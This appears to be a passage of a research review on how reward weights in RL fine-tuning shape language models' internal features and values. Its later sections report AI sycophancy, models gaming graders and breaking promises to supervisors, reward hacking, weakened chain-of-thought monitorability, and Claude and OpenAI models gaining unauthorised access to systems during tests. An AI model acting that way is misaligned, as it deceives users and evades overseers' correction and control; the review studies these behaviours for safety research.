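
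Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under supervised training, many of the same features stayed on the list. Under reinforcement learning, the lists for neighbouring checkpoints hardly overlapped until near the end of training. This seems to conflict with the steady features that Du and colleagues tracked, but the shared SAE is more reliable for tracking features across checkpoints. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature number in one crosscoder need not correspond to the same number in another. Also, if reinforcement learning makes few features specific to the trained model, the order of the top 50 may be mostly noise.

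To find features behind the improvement on other subjects, they selected questions that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on these questions in all five subject tests, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. Setting them to a fixed high value made the starting models solve 12.5% to 56% of those questions.

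The selection of questions inflates these figures. The starting model got every selected question wrong, so any change to its answers can only improve its score. An intervention that made it guess at random among four options would get 25% right. Only the larger effects are therefore good evidence that the features matter, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features.

A third approach measures connections instead of features. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated how much a model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ would change if they removed the output $O$ of one component from the input $H$ of a later one:

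$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle$$

Activation intensity here means the average size of these estimates. The comparison covers four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement or preference training. On GSM8K, using the longest stretch of text tested, intensity was 13% higher after training in a GRPO model, 20% higher in a PPO model and 1% lower in a DPO model. The estimates also became more varied after GRPO and PPO.

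This broad increase is compatible with only a few SAE features changing, because a model can use its existing connections more strongly without representing anything new. The measure also depends on how sensitive the prediction error is to each component, not only on how active the component is. The contrast with DPO is weak evidence because there was only one DPO pair, and it used a different starting model and different data.

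In a better comparison of preference methods, Sinha and colleagues applied six of them to each of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of the same preference dataset. They then trained probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 on a conversation test before this training, 6.36 after GRPO, 6.23 after PPO and 6.45 after DPO. Compared with the original model, the probes distinguished preferred answers better after GRPO, about as well after PPO and less well after DPO. So models trained on much the same preferences with different objectives can have similar scores but differ internally. The internal effects also varied between model families, so a result for one starting model may not hold for another.

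### The toxicity case

Training can improve a model's outputs while leaving unwanted features in place. Lee and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make a language model less toxic and found that the neurons that promote toxic words were still there. They attribute the improvement to slight changes in earlier layers that made these neurons less active.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later tested how much of the improvement this explains. It set the activations of toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO values. Depending on the model, this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest must have come from changes elsewhere in the network. The finding that the toxic neurons survived still stands, but researchers who track only the features with obvious names can miss most of the effect, and the same could happen when they compare two reward weightings.

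### Which parameters move

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning visibly changed only about 5% to 30% of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas supervised training usually changed most of them. They counted preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. When they repeated the training and let only the parameters that had changed move, they got nearly the same model.

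They then checked whether different runs change the same parameters. The two figures in a cell give the overlap as a share of each run's changed parameters:

| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance | Overlap divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% | 1.65 |
| Training data | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% | 1.83 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% | 2.57 |

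Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the changed subnetwork carries over between training conditions. The table also includes a seed baseline, which is rare in this field. Relative to chance, runs with different data overlapped at least as much as runs that differed only in their seed. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how many parameters each run changed, and the last row uses a different starting model. But nothing in them suggests that the location of the changes depends on what the training rewarded.

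Which parameters reinforcement learning changes seems to depend mainly on the starting model. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In one set of matrices, 58% of the parameters that changed in at least one model of a pair changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they rotated the starting model's parameters in a way that preserved its function, this extra overlap disappeared.

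Zhu and colleagues also show that the sparsity is partly an artefact of rounding. Models usually store parameters in bfloat16, a format with only about three significant digits. A parameter near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding erases much smaller updates. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. Parameters that appear unchanged may therefore have received updates too small to register.

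Two runs can also change the same parameter in opposite directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that reinforcement-trained models take different shortcuts through parameter space, while supervised models converge along shared directions. Overlap in the parameters that two runs change is therefore weak evidence that the resulting policies compute answers the same way.

### Near rank-one updates

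Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, asked how many independent directions an update needs. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the network's matrices after training and before. It can be written as a sum of simple matrices, in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

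Each term responds to one input pattern, $v_i$, and writes one output pattern, $u_i$. Cai and colleagues kept only the first term in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. The resulting model averaged 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. Updates from supervised training did not have this property.

That percentage is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper's summary describes it as a share of the improvement. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy scores 79.2% and has kept 96% of the gain. If accuracy starts at 75% instead, a model with the same score has kept only 84% of the gain.

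Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were almost full-rank, meaning nearly every $\sigma_i$ was above zero. Both results can be true, because a count of nonzero terms ignores their sizes. One large term and thousands of tiny ones make a matrix full-rank even if the first term accounts for nearly all of the update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) adds that on the input side, training reorganises features of the context in complex ways that low-rank matrices capture poorly. This qualification matters for feature reliance, which concerns the inputs a network responds to.

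In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied a weighting and then examined the updates. They divided the negative advantages in training by a number $\delta$, so that failures counted twice as much at $\delta = 0.5$ and half as much at $\delta = 2$. A developer can choose $\delta$ much like a reward weight, though it isn't strictly one because it acts after the algorithm has subtracted the group's mean reward.

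The policy's entropy collapsed when successes counted for more and rose when failures did. In the second case, the update in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed to a single direction. This happens because making one token less probable makes all others slightly more probable, including those the model never writes. With balanced advantages, the pushes on these unused tokens cancel. At $\delta = 0.5$, a group with two correct and two wrong answers has advantages of 0.5, 0.5, −1 and −1, which leaves a net push. The optimiser rescales each parameter's step, so even this tiny push can move every unused token by a full step, in the same direction whatever the prompt.

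The low rank of an update does not by itself show what the update contains. Cai and colleagues found that a rank-one update can contain most of what a model has learned, but it can also contain almost nothing about what separates right answers from wrong ones.

### From small changes to reward weights

If reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, two policies trained from that model under slightly different reward weights would both be close to it, and so to each other. But they could still differ from each other as much as either differs from the starting model, so small changes don't show that the reward weights are unimportant.

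The correlation of 0.42 between Du and colleagues' runs gives a rough estimate of how far apart policies end up when trained on the same reward with different algorithms. If both policies drift the same distance from the starting model, and the rank correlation is treated as an ordinary one, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-0.42)} \approx 1.08$ times that drift. They would then be slightly further from each other than from the starting model. Nobody has made the same calculation for two values of a reward weight.

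The size of an internal change is also a poor guide to its effect. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from a model's early activity whether it would answer correctly, then picked the 1% of a layer's units that the probe relied on most. Setting these units to zero in a single layer cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random units hardly changed accuracy. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may have unusually large activations. Zeroing units is also far more drastic than a small shift in training. But single persona features also changed how often models misbehaved, so a reward weight that affected only a few features could still redirect a policy's behavior.

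The choice of tasks may hide such effects. Most of these studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained or tested them on mathematics, where the reward usually checks only the answer and perhaps its format, goals that rarely conflict. A reward that trades off honesty against warmth, or helpfulness against caution, could require the policy to use different information about the user or the request. The before-and-after studies of mathematics provide little evidence about such cases.

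These studies compare a model before and after training, rather than models trained with different reward weights. Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to varying a reward weight in the strict sense. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The share of parameters that stayed unchanged was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. These similar shares do not show whether training changed the same parameters in both runs, or whether the two policies came to rely on the same features.

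## Evidence from developers' own training runs

Most of the experiments above used small models, short runs or tasks built for the purpose. Commercial developers train much larger models on rewards with many components, so their published accounts are valuable, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about reward weights. Developers usually change several things at once and rarely repeat a full training run. They also choose what to publish, and tend to explain failures that users have already noticed. If a new weight changed a model's internal reasoning but not its visible behaviour, there would probably be no public account of it.

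### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it clearly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly explained that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

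The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the change in the reward. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

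Adding a component to the reward can reduce the influence of the old ones even if the developer doesn't change their weights. Suppose the training algorithm rescales the total reward to a fixed standard deviation, as GRPO does, and the new component has the same standard deviation as the old total and varies independently of it. The combined standard deviation is then $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so after rescaling, the old components have only about 71% of their former influence. OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used or what the weights were.

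Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A hypothetical example shows how such tests can miss a problem that the changes cause together. Suppose an accurate answer originally receives 0.10 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.04. The lead is 0.06 after one change and 0.02 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.02. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 and equal starting probabilities for the two answers, the optimal policy would flatter 0.2% of the time after one change, 12% after two and 88% after all three.

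OpenAI also failed to detect the sycophancy when it tested the combined update. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it. That user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If such ratings favour flattery, sycophancy would have improved the model's results in the trial.

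By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

This episode is good evidence that a modest-looking change to a reward can alter a deployed model's behaviour in ways its developer neither wants nor detects. It is weaker evidence about small changes to reward weights, because the update added a new component. It is also unclear how new the data was, since the first of the two accounts describes user ratings as a normal part of OpenAI's training. Without a run that included everything except the new signal, OpenAI could offer only an "early assessment" of the cause.

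Neither account compares the two versions' internal features. The updated model's internal assessment of what is true may have come to depend more on the user's opinion. Or that assessment may have stayed the same while the model became more likely to give the answers the user wanted to hear. OpenAI says the new system prompt mitigated much of the harm, so the model could still give more balanced answers when instructed to. This fits the second possibility slightly better, but an instruction can also change which features a model uses.

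### Learning what the grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research later tested directly whether training changes the reasons for a model's choices. A model that does what its developer intends behaves identically to one that does whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes in this way.

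They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preference, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

In early trials, the researchers taught models only one party's preference, and this did not work. A model that learned that European law required a certain coding style might conclude that OpenAI's leadership wanted it too. So in the main experiments, every set of documents gave two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model might learn that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, and a second copy would learn the reverse. The measure is

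$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model's code has feature $f$ after training on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The second term is how often it has $f$ after training on documents with those preferences swapped. A positive gap means the grader's preference affects the code more than $D$'s does. To compare two parties other than the grader, the researchers put one of them in $G$'s place.

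Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. They used three coding-style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation. Testing every pair of parties in both directions took 36 separately trained copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely, and smaller and less consistent in the other two.

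They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
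| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the two preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the rise and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. One was that the late checkpoint had absorbed the documents better. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule this out by themselves, because a model with no preference between two parties will show no gap however well it remembers what they want.

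They also tested the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained two models to exploit flaws in their tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations.

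The study did not vary a reward weight or measure internal activity, and its checkpoints came from a single run. However, it changed what a model had learned and observed the effect, which tests the model's reasons more directly than ordinary output scores do. The result still matters for reward weights because, if a model's honesty depends on what it expects its grader to reward, raising the weight on honesty may only teach it that graders now reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example of how far this dependence can go. A late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones.

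Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs that Anthropic found inside its own models during training. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished easily exploited training environments from others, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This intervention is strong evidence that a commercial model relied on an internal representation of its grader, but it does not show whether the model would have relied on it more or less under other reward weights.

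Penalising visible signs of reward-seeking may not help. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues on theoretical grounds that selecting against noticeable reward-seekers could favour policies that are harder to detect, such as those that give up reward to keep their influence over the model's future behaviour. If so, a new penalty term could change a policy's motives while making its behaviour look better.

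### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3 but did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3's developer, the research institute Ai2, has published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards.

The amount of reinforcement learning might explain some of this difference between the two models. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that extending the largest model's run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI has not published a figure for o3, but its run may well have been much larger, and the gap in o3 grew with training. The order of training also differs. Olmo went through preference training before training on verifiable rewards, which may have given it habits that the later stage did not remove.

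The method could also have missed a real effect. It works only if the model recalls the invented documents during the task, and Højmark and colleagues report low recall in some of their own evaluations. vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, whereas OpenAI retrained all of o3's parameters. This is unlikely to fully explain the different results, because adapters were enough to produce large gaps in gpt-oss-120b. One positive and one negative result are too few to establish how often training with verifiable rewards produces reward-seeking.

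### The same reward with a different prompt

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to reward hack in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The models first learned about possible hacks from prompts or synthetic documents. After reinforcement learning taught them to hack, they also misbehaved on unrelated tests, much as other models do after training on insecure code. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a partial reproduction outside Anthropic's environments.

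In the most relevant runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed only how the prompt described hacking. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but misbehaved much less on unrelated tests. On its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic reports a related effect in supervised training. A model trained on demonstrations of hacked tests did not learn to hack if the training prompts had asked for hacks. It could fit the demonstrations by following instructions, without becoming more inclined to hack in general.

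The Price equation suggests why the description matters. Suppose half of a model's attempts are hacks, which always earn a reward of 1, while honest attempts earn it 40% of the time. The covariance between reward and hacking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Under an ordinary prompt, every hack defies the user's wishes and no honest attempt does, so the covariance between reward and defiance is also 0.15. If the prompt permits hacks, no attempt defies the user's wishes and this second covariance is zero. Training then promotes hacking as strongly as before but no longer promotes defiance. Redwood Research similarly notes that inoculation prompting lets a model with good motives earn close to the maximum reward.

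The description could also determine how much a reward weight matters. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that catches half of all hacks and deducts $c$ from the reward for each one caught. A hack then earns $1 - 0.5c$ on average, and at $c = 1.2$ this equals the 0.4 earned by an honest attempt. Under an ordinary prompt, training promotes defiance at $c = 1.1$ and suppresses it at $c = 1.3$. Under the permissive prompt, training neither promotes nor suppresses defiance at these values, although the penalty still determines whether hacking spreads.

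Nobody measured these covariances in Anthropic's models, and the runs varied the prompt rather than a reward weight. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation. But Anthropic's comparison isolates a single change much better than the GPT-4o episode. It shows that identical rewards can produce models with different dispositions, so a comparison of two reward weights must also keep the prompts the same.

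### Other effects that developers did not intend

Some rewards affect text they were not meant to score. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that exposed about 8% of the models' chains of thought (their written reasoning) to the reward function. If part of the reward penalised signs of cheating, and the exposed cases were a random sample, the average pressure against writing about a plan to cheat would have been about 8% of what full exposure would have produced. Nobody chose that weight, but even weak pressure can matter if nothing else in the reward opposes it.

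Redwood Research argues that the error significantly reduces confidence that the models' written reasoning reveals any intent to misbehave. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. A later report disclosed more errors. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, they included direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Measuring the effect of any of these errors would require a similar model trained without it.

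Rewards for completing tasks may have contributed to a series of security incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI's models also breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies paused some training and named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation despite evidence to the contrary. Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's case, described the models' behaviour as an attempt to score well rather than a longer-term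 scheme.

Anthropic wrote in its assessment of the incidents that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Removing an environment sets its share of the training to zero, so comparing models trained with and without it would provide evidence about the effect of weights as well as about safety. No developer has published such a comparison, so the link between particular environments and these incidents rests mainly on the companies' own judgement.

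Open training data allows a more precise diagnosis. In September 2026, Ai2 described a method that predicts from preference data how training will change a model. Applied to Olmo, it flagged a decline in how the model handled harmful requests, which researchers would have known to test for. It also flagged a group of prompts showing that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Because Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected answers, the researchers could trace both changes to individual comparisons. Outsiders can't do the same for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI has not released the user ratings behind it.

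## Training methods that make values depend less on reward weights

Developers who cannot justify one exact set of reward weights might prefer a training method that has value stability. Such a method produces policies that have the same priorities and rely on the same features under every set of weights the developers consider equally defensible. Several existing methods might help, although researchers developed most of them for other purposes.

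### A test for value stability

Before they see any results, the designers write down the range of weights they would defend, such as 0.05 to 0.20 for a length penalty. They then train policies with several seeds at both ends of the range and at a few points in between. For each policy, they measure how much it relies on each feature and which answer it prefers when reward components conflict.

A training method passes this test only if the effect of the weights and the seed baseline are both small. A ratio near 1 between them is not enough. In the earlier length-penalty example, the difference between weights was 0.08 and the baseline was 0.033. A method that lowers the difference to 0.035 has made feature reliance more stable. Raising the baseline to 0.08 would also bring the ratio down to 1, but only because the random seed would then matter as much as the weight did. The policies also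 have to learn the task, since a model that training leaves unchanged would show no effect from either the weights or the seed.

### Stronger regularisation

The simplest option is a larger KL coefficient $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ halves the effect that any change in the weights has on the optimal policy's log-odds between two answers, but it also halves the effect of everything else in the reward.

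Take the warm answer A and the brief answer B from the theory of optimal policies, and suppose the same policy also has to choose between a right and a wrong answer whose rewards differ by 1. If the answers in each pair start out equally probable, the optimal policy has these probabilities:

| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A, weight on warmth 0.4 | 40% | 49% |
| Answer A, weight on warmth 0.6 | 60% | 51% |
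| The right answer | almost 100% | 88% |

The larger penalty almost removes the dependence on the weight, but the policy now gets 12% of these questions wrong. An entropy bonus limits the change in a similar way but makes the answers more random.

A strong KL penalty also preserves the starting model's priorities, which depend on earlier data choices. It's unclear whether the penalty makes the model's reliance on features more stable, because Mukherjee and colleagues compared only how many parameters changed with and without it.

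### Constraints in place of fixed weights

A constraint specifies how much harm is acceptable instead of how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$ for harmfulness, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The policy should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

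so $-d$ is the highest average cost allowed. The algorithm trains the policy on $R - \lambda C$, divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the scale steady, and updates the multiplier $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the policy's parameters at step $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of the updates. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a reward weight that the algorithm adjusts itself, based on the average cost. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, $\lambda$ rises to 1.083 if the average cost is 2 units above the threshold and falls to 0.923 if it is 2 units below.

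In theory, a constraint can also make the optimal policy change gradually where a fixed weight would make it jump. Suppose a direct answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 1, and a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With a fixed weight $\nu$ on cost, their rewards are $1-\nu$ and $0.5+\nu$, so the optimal policy switches completely from direct to cautious as $\nu$ rises past 0.25. If the designer instead requires an average cost of at most 0, the optimal policy gives the direct answer half the time. Raising the limit to 0.02 increases that share only to 51%.

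For this to happen in training, the multiplier has to settle at 0.25, but it may overshoot repeatedly and make the policy swing between the two answers. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard guarantee, which requires simplifying assumptions and covers the average over training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses a variant designed to make the final policy converge. The designer still has to supply a threshold for every constraint in this variant.

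Thresholds can be as arbitrary as weights. Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two, and they also changed $\alpha$ and the starting value of $\lambda$ between rounds. The threshold is in the cost model's units, so choosing −3 over −2 is hard to justify. The constraint also applies only to the average cost. If 95 answers score −4 each on the cost model and five score 16 each, the average is −3 and the policy meets the −3 threshold.

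To test their adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the best fixed weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. This is good evidence that an adaptive weight can beat a coarse sweep of fixed ones. But it doesn't show that the resulting values are stable, because the comparison did not include neighbouring thresholds. The comparison also measured only the models' behaviour, not their internal reasoning.

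Moskovitz and colleagues try to base the thresholds on evidence. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue conversations, with one reward for resembling the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Beyond a certain point, which they call the proxy point, raising either reward lowered a separate evaluation score. They use these points as thresholds $\theta_i$ and adjust each multiplier according to how far the policy's average reward $v_i$ falls short:

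$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)\big)$$

In one version, the main goal is to keep the policy as close to the starting model as the thresholds allow.

These thresholds are less arbitrary, but they depend on the evaluation score, an average of several automatic text measures that the researchers chose. The best combination of values for the two rewards also differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately, so adding a reward can change the right threshold for the others. Finding the proxy points takes either several training runs or a search during a single run. The curves showing these points average five seeds, more than most papers in this literature use. Moskovitz and colleagues did not examine the policies' internal features.

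Some methods that look like constraints are ordinary weighted sums. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a constrained problem but keeps the multipliers fixed throughout training. Other methods remove the weights completely. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), an answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes separate tests for format, length and diversity, and 0 if it fails any of them. Designers then choose pass marks instead of weights, and an answer that narrowly fails one test gets the same reward as an answer that fails all three.

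Developers can also set the trade-off between reward and cost after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's parameters frozen and balances the two while the model generates an answer. Changing the trade-off therefore affects which answer is chosen, but not the model's internal processing of any given text.

### Normalising each reward separately

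GRPO adds the rewards first and then standardises the total, which discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead standardise each reward within the group of answers, multiply it by its weight, and then add:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards with equal weights. Before that final step, the advantages are:

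| First answer's rewards | Second answer's rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO reinforces an answer equally whether it meets one goal or both, while GDPO reinforces it twice as strongly when it meets both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them gives different combinations of rewards the same training signal. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can still lose information. If three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the two standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel under GDPO too. Liu and colleagues use this example but write that GDPO would give the answers nonzero advantages.

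For value stability, the main benefit of normalising each reward separately is that the reward's units no longer matter. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a very similar method, that multiplying any reward by a positive constant leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Under GRPO, the reward that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

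Normalising each reward separately can prevent bizarre results. When Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO to translate English into readable Japanese, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. In one example, the model answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability because its answer contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini chose the GRPO model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

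The explicit weights $w_k$ remain, and setting them all to 1 is not neutral, because the effective penalty for a violation depends on how common violations are. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a safety rule, its standardised safety score is −3.75. If eight break it, each scores −0.97. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that an unsafe answer can still receive a positive total advantage. In a group of four, the only answer to break the rule scores −1.5 for safety, but if it is also the only one to meet two other goals, it gains 1.5 for each and its total is +1.5.

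Liu and colleagues wanted the policy to follow its reward weights more closely, which is almost the opposite of value stability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They regard this as a problem because a developer who lowers a weight usually wants the policy to respond.

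One solution is to give the length reward only when the answer is also correct. Without this condition, the ranking of answers depends on the weights, and with equal weights a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. With the condition, short correct answers rank above long correct ones, which rank above wrong ones, whatever the size of the length weight. With GDPO, the condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

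With the conditioned reward, as with an ordinary length penalty, the weight still determines whether a small gain in accuracy is worth longer reasoning. But Liu and colleagues found that overlong answers increased more steadily as they lowered the weight on the conditioned reward than with the ordinary penalty, which gave them better control.

Separate normalisation does not always work. *What Broke & Why* reports four failed runs with variants of it, and attributes the failures to treating minor rewards equally, which diluted the correctness signal. One of these runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the evidence against the method is limited. The book recommends keeping correctness dominant and giving other rewards only for correct answers, as in Liu and colleagues' length reward. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, a successor to GDPO shifts training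 away from rewards that the policy already earns reliably, but it also starts from weights set by the developer.

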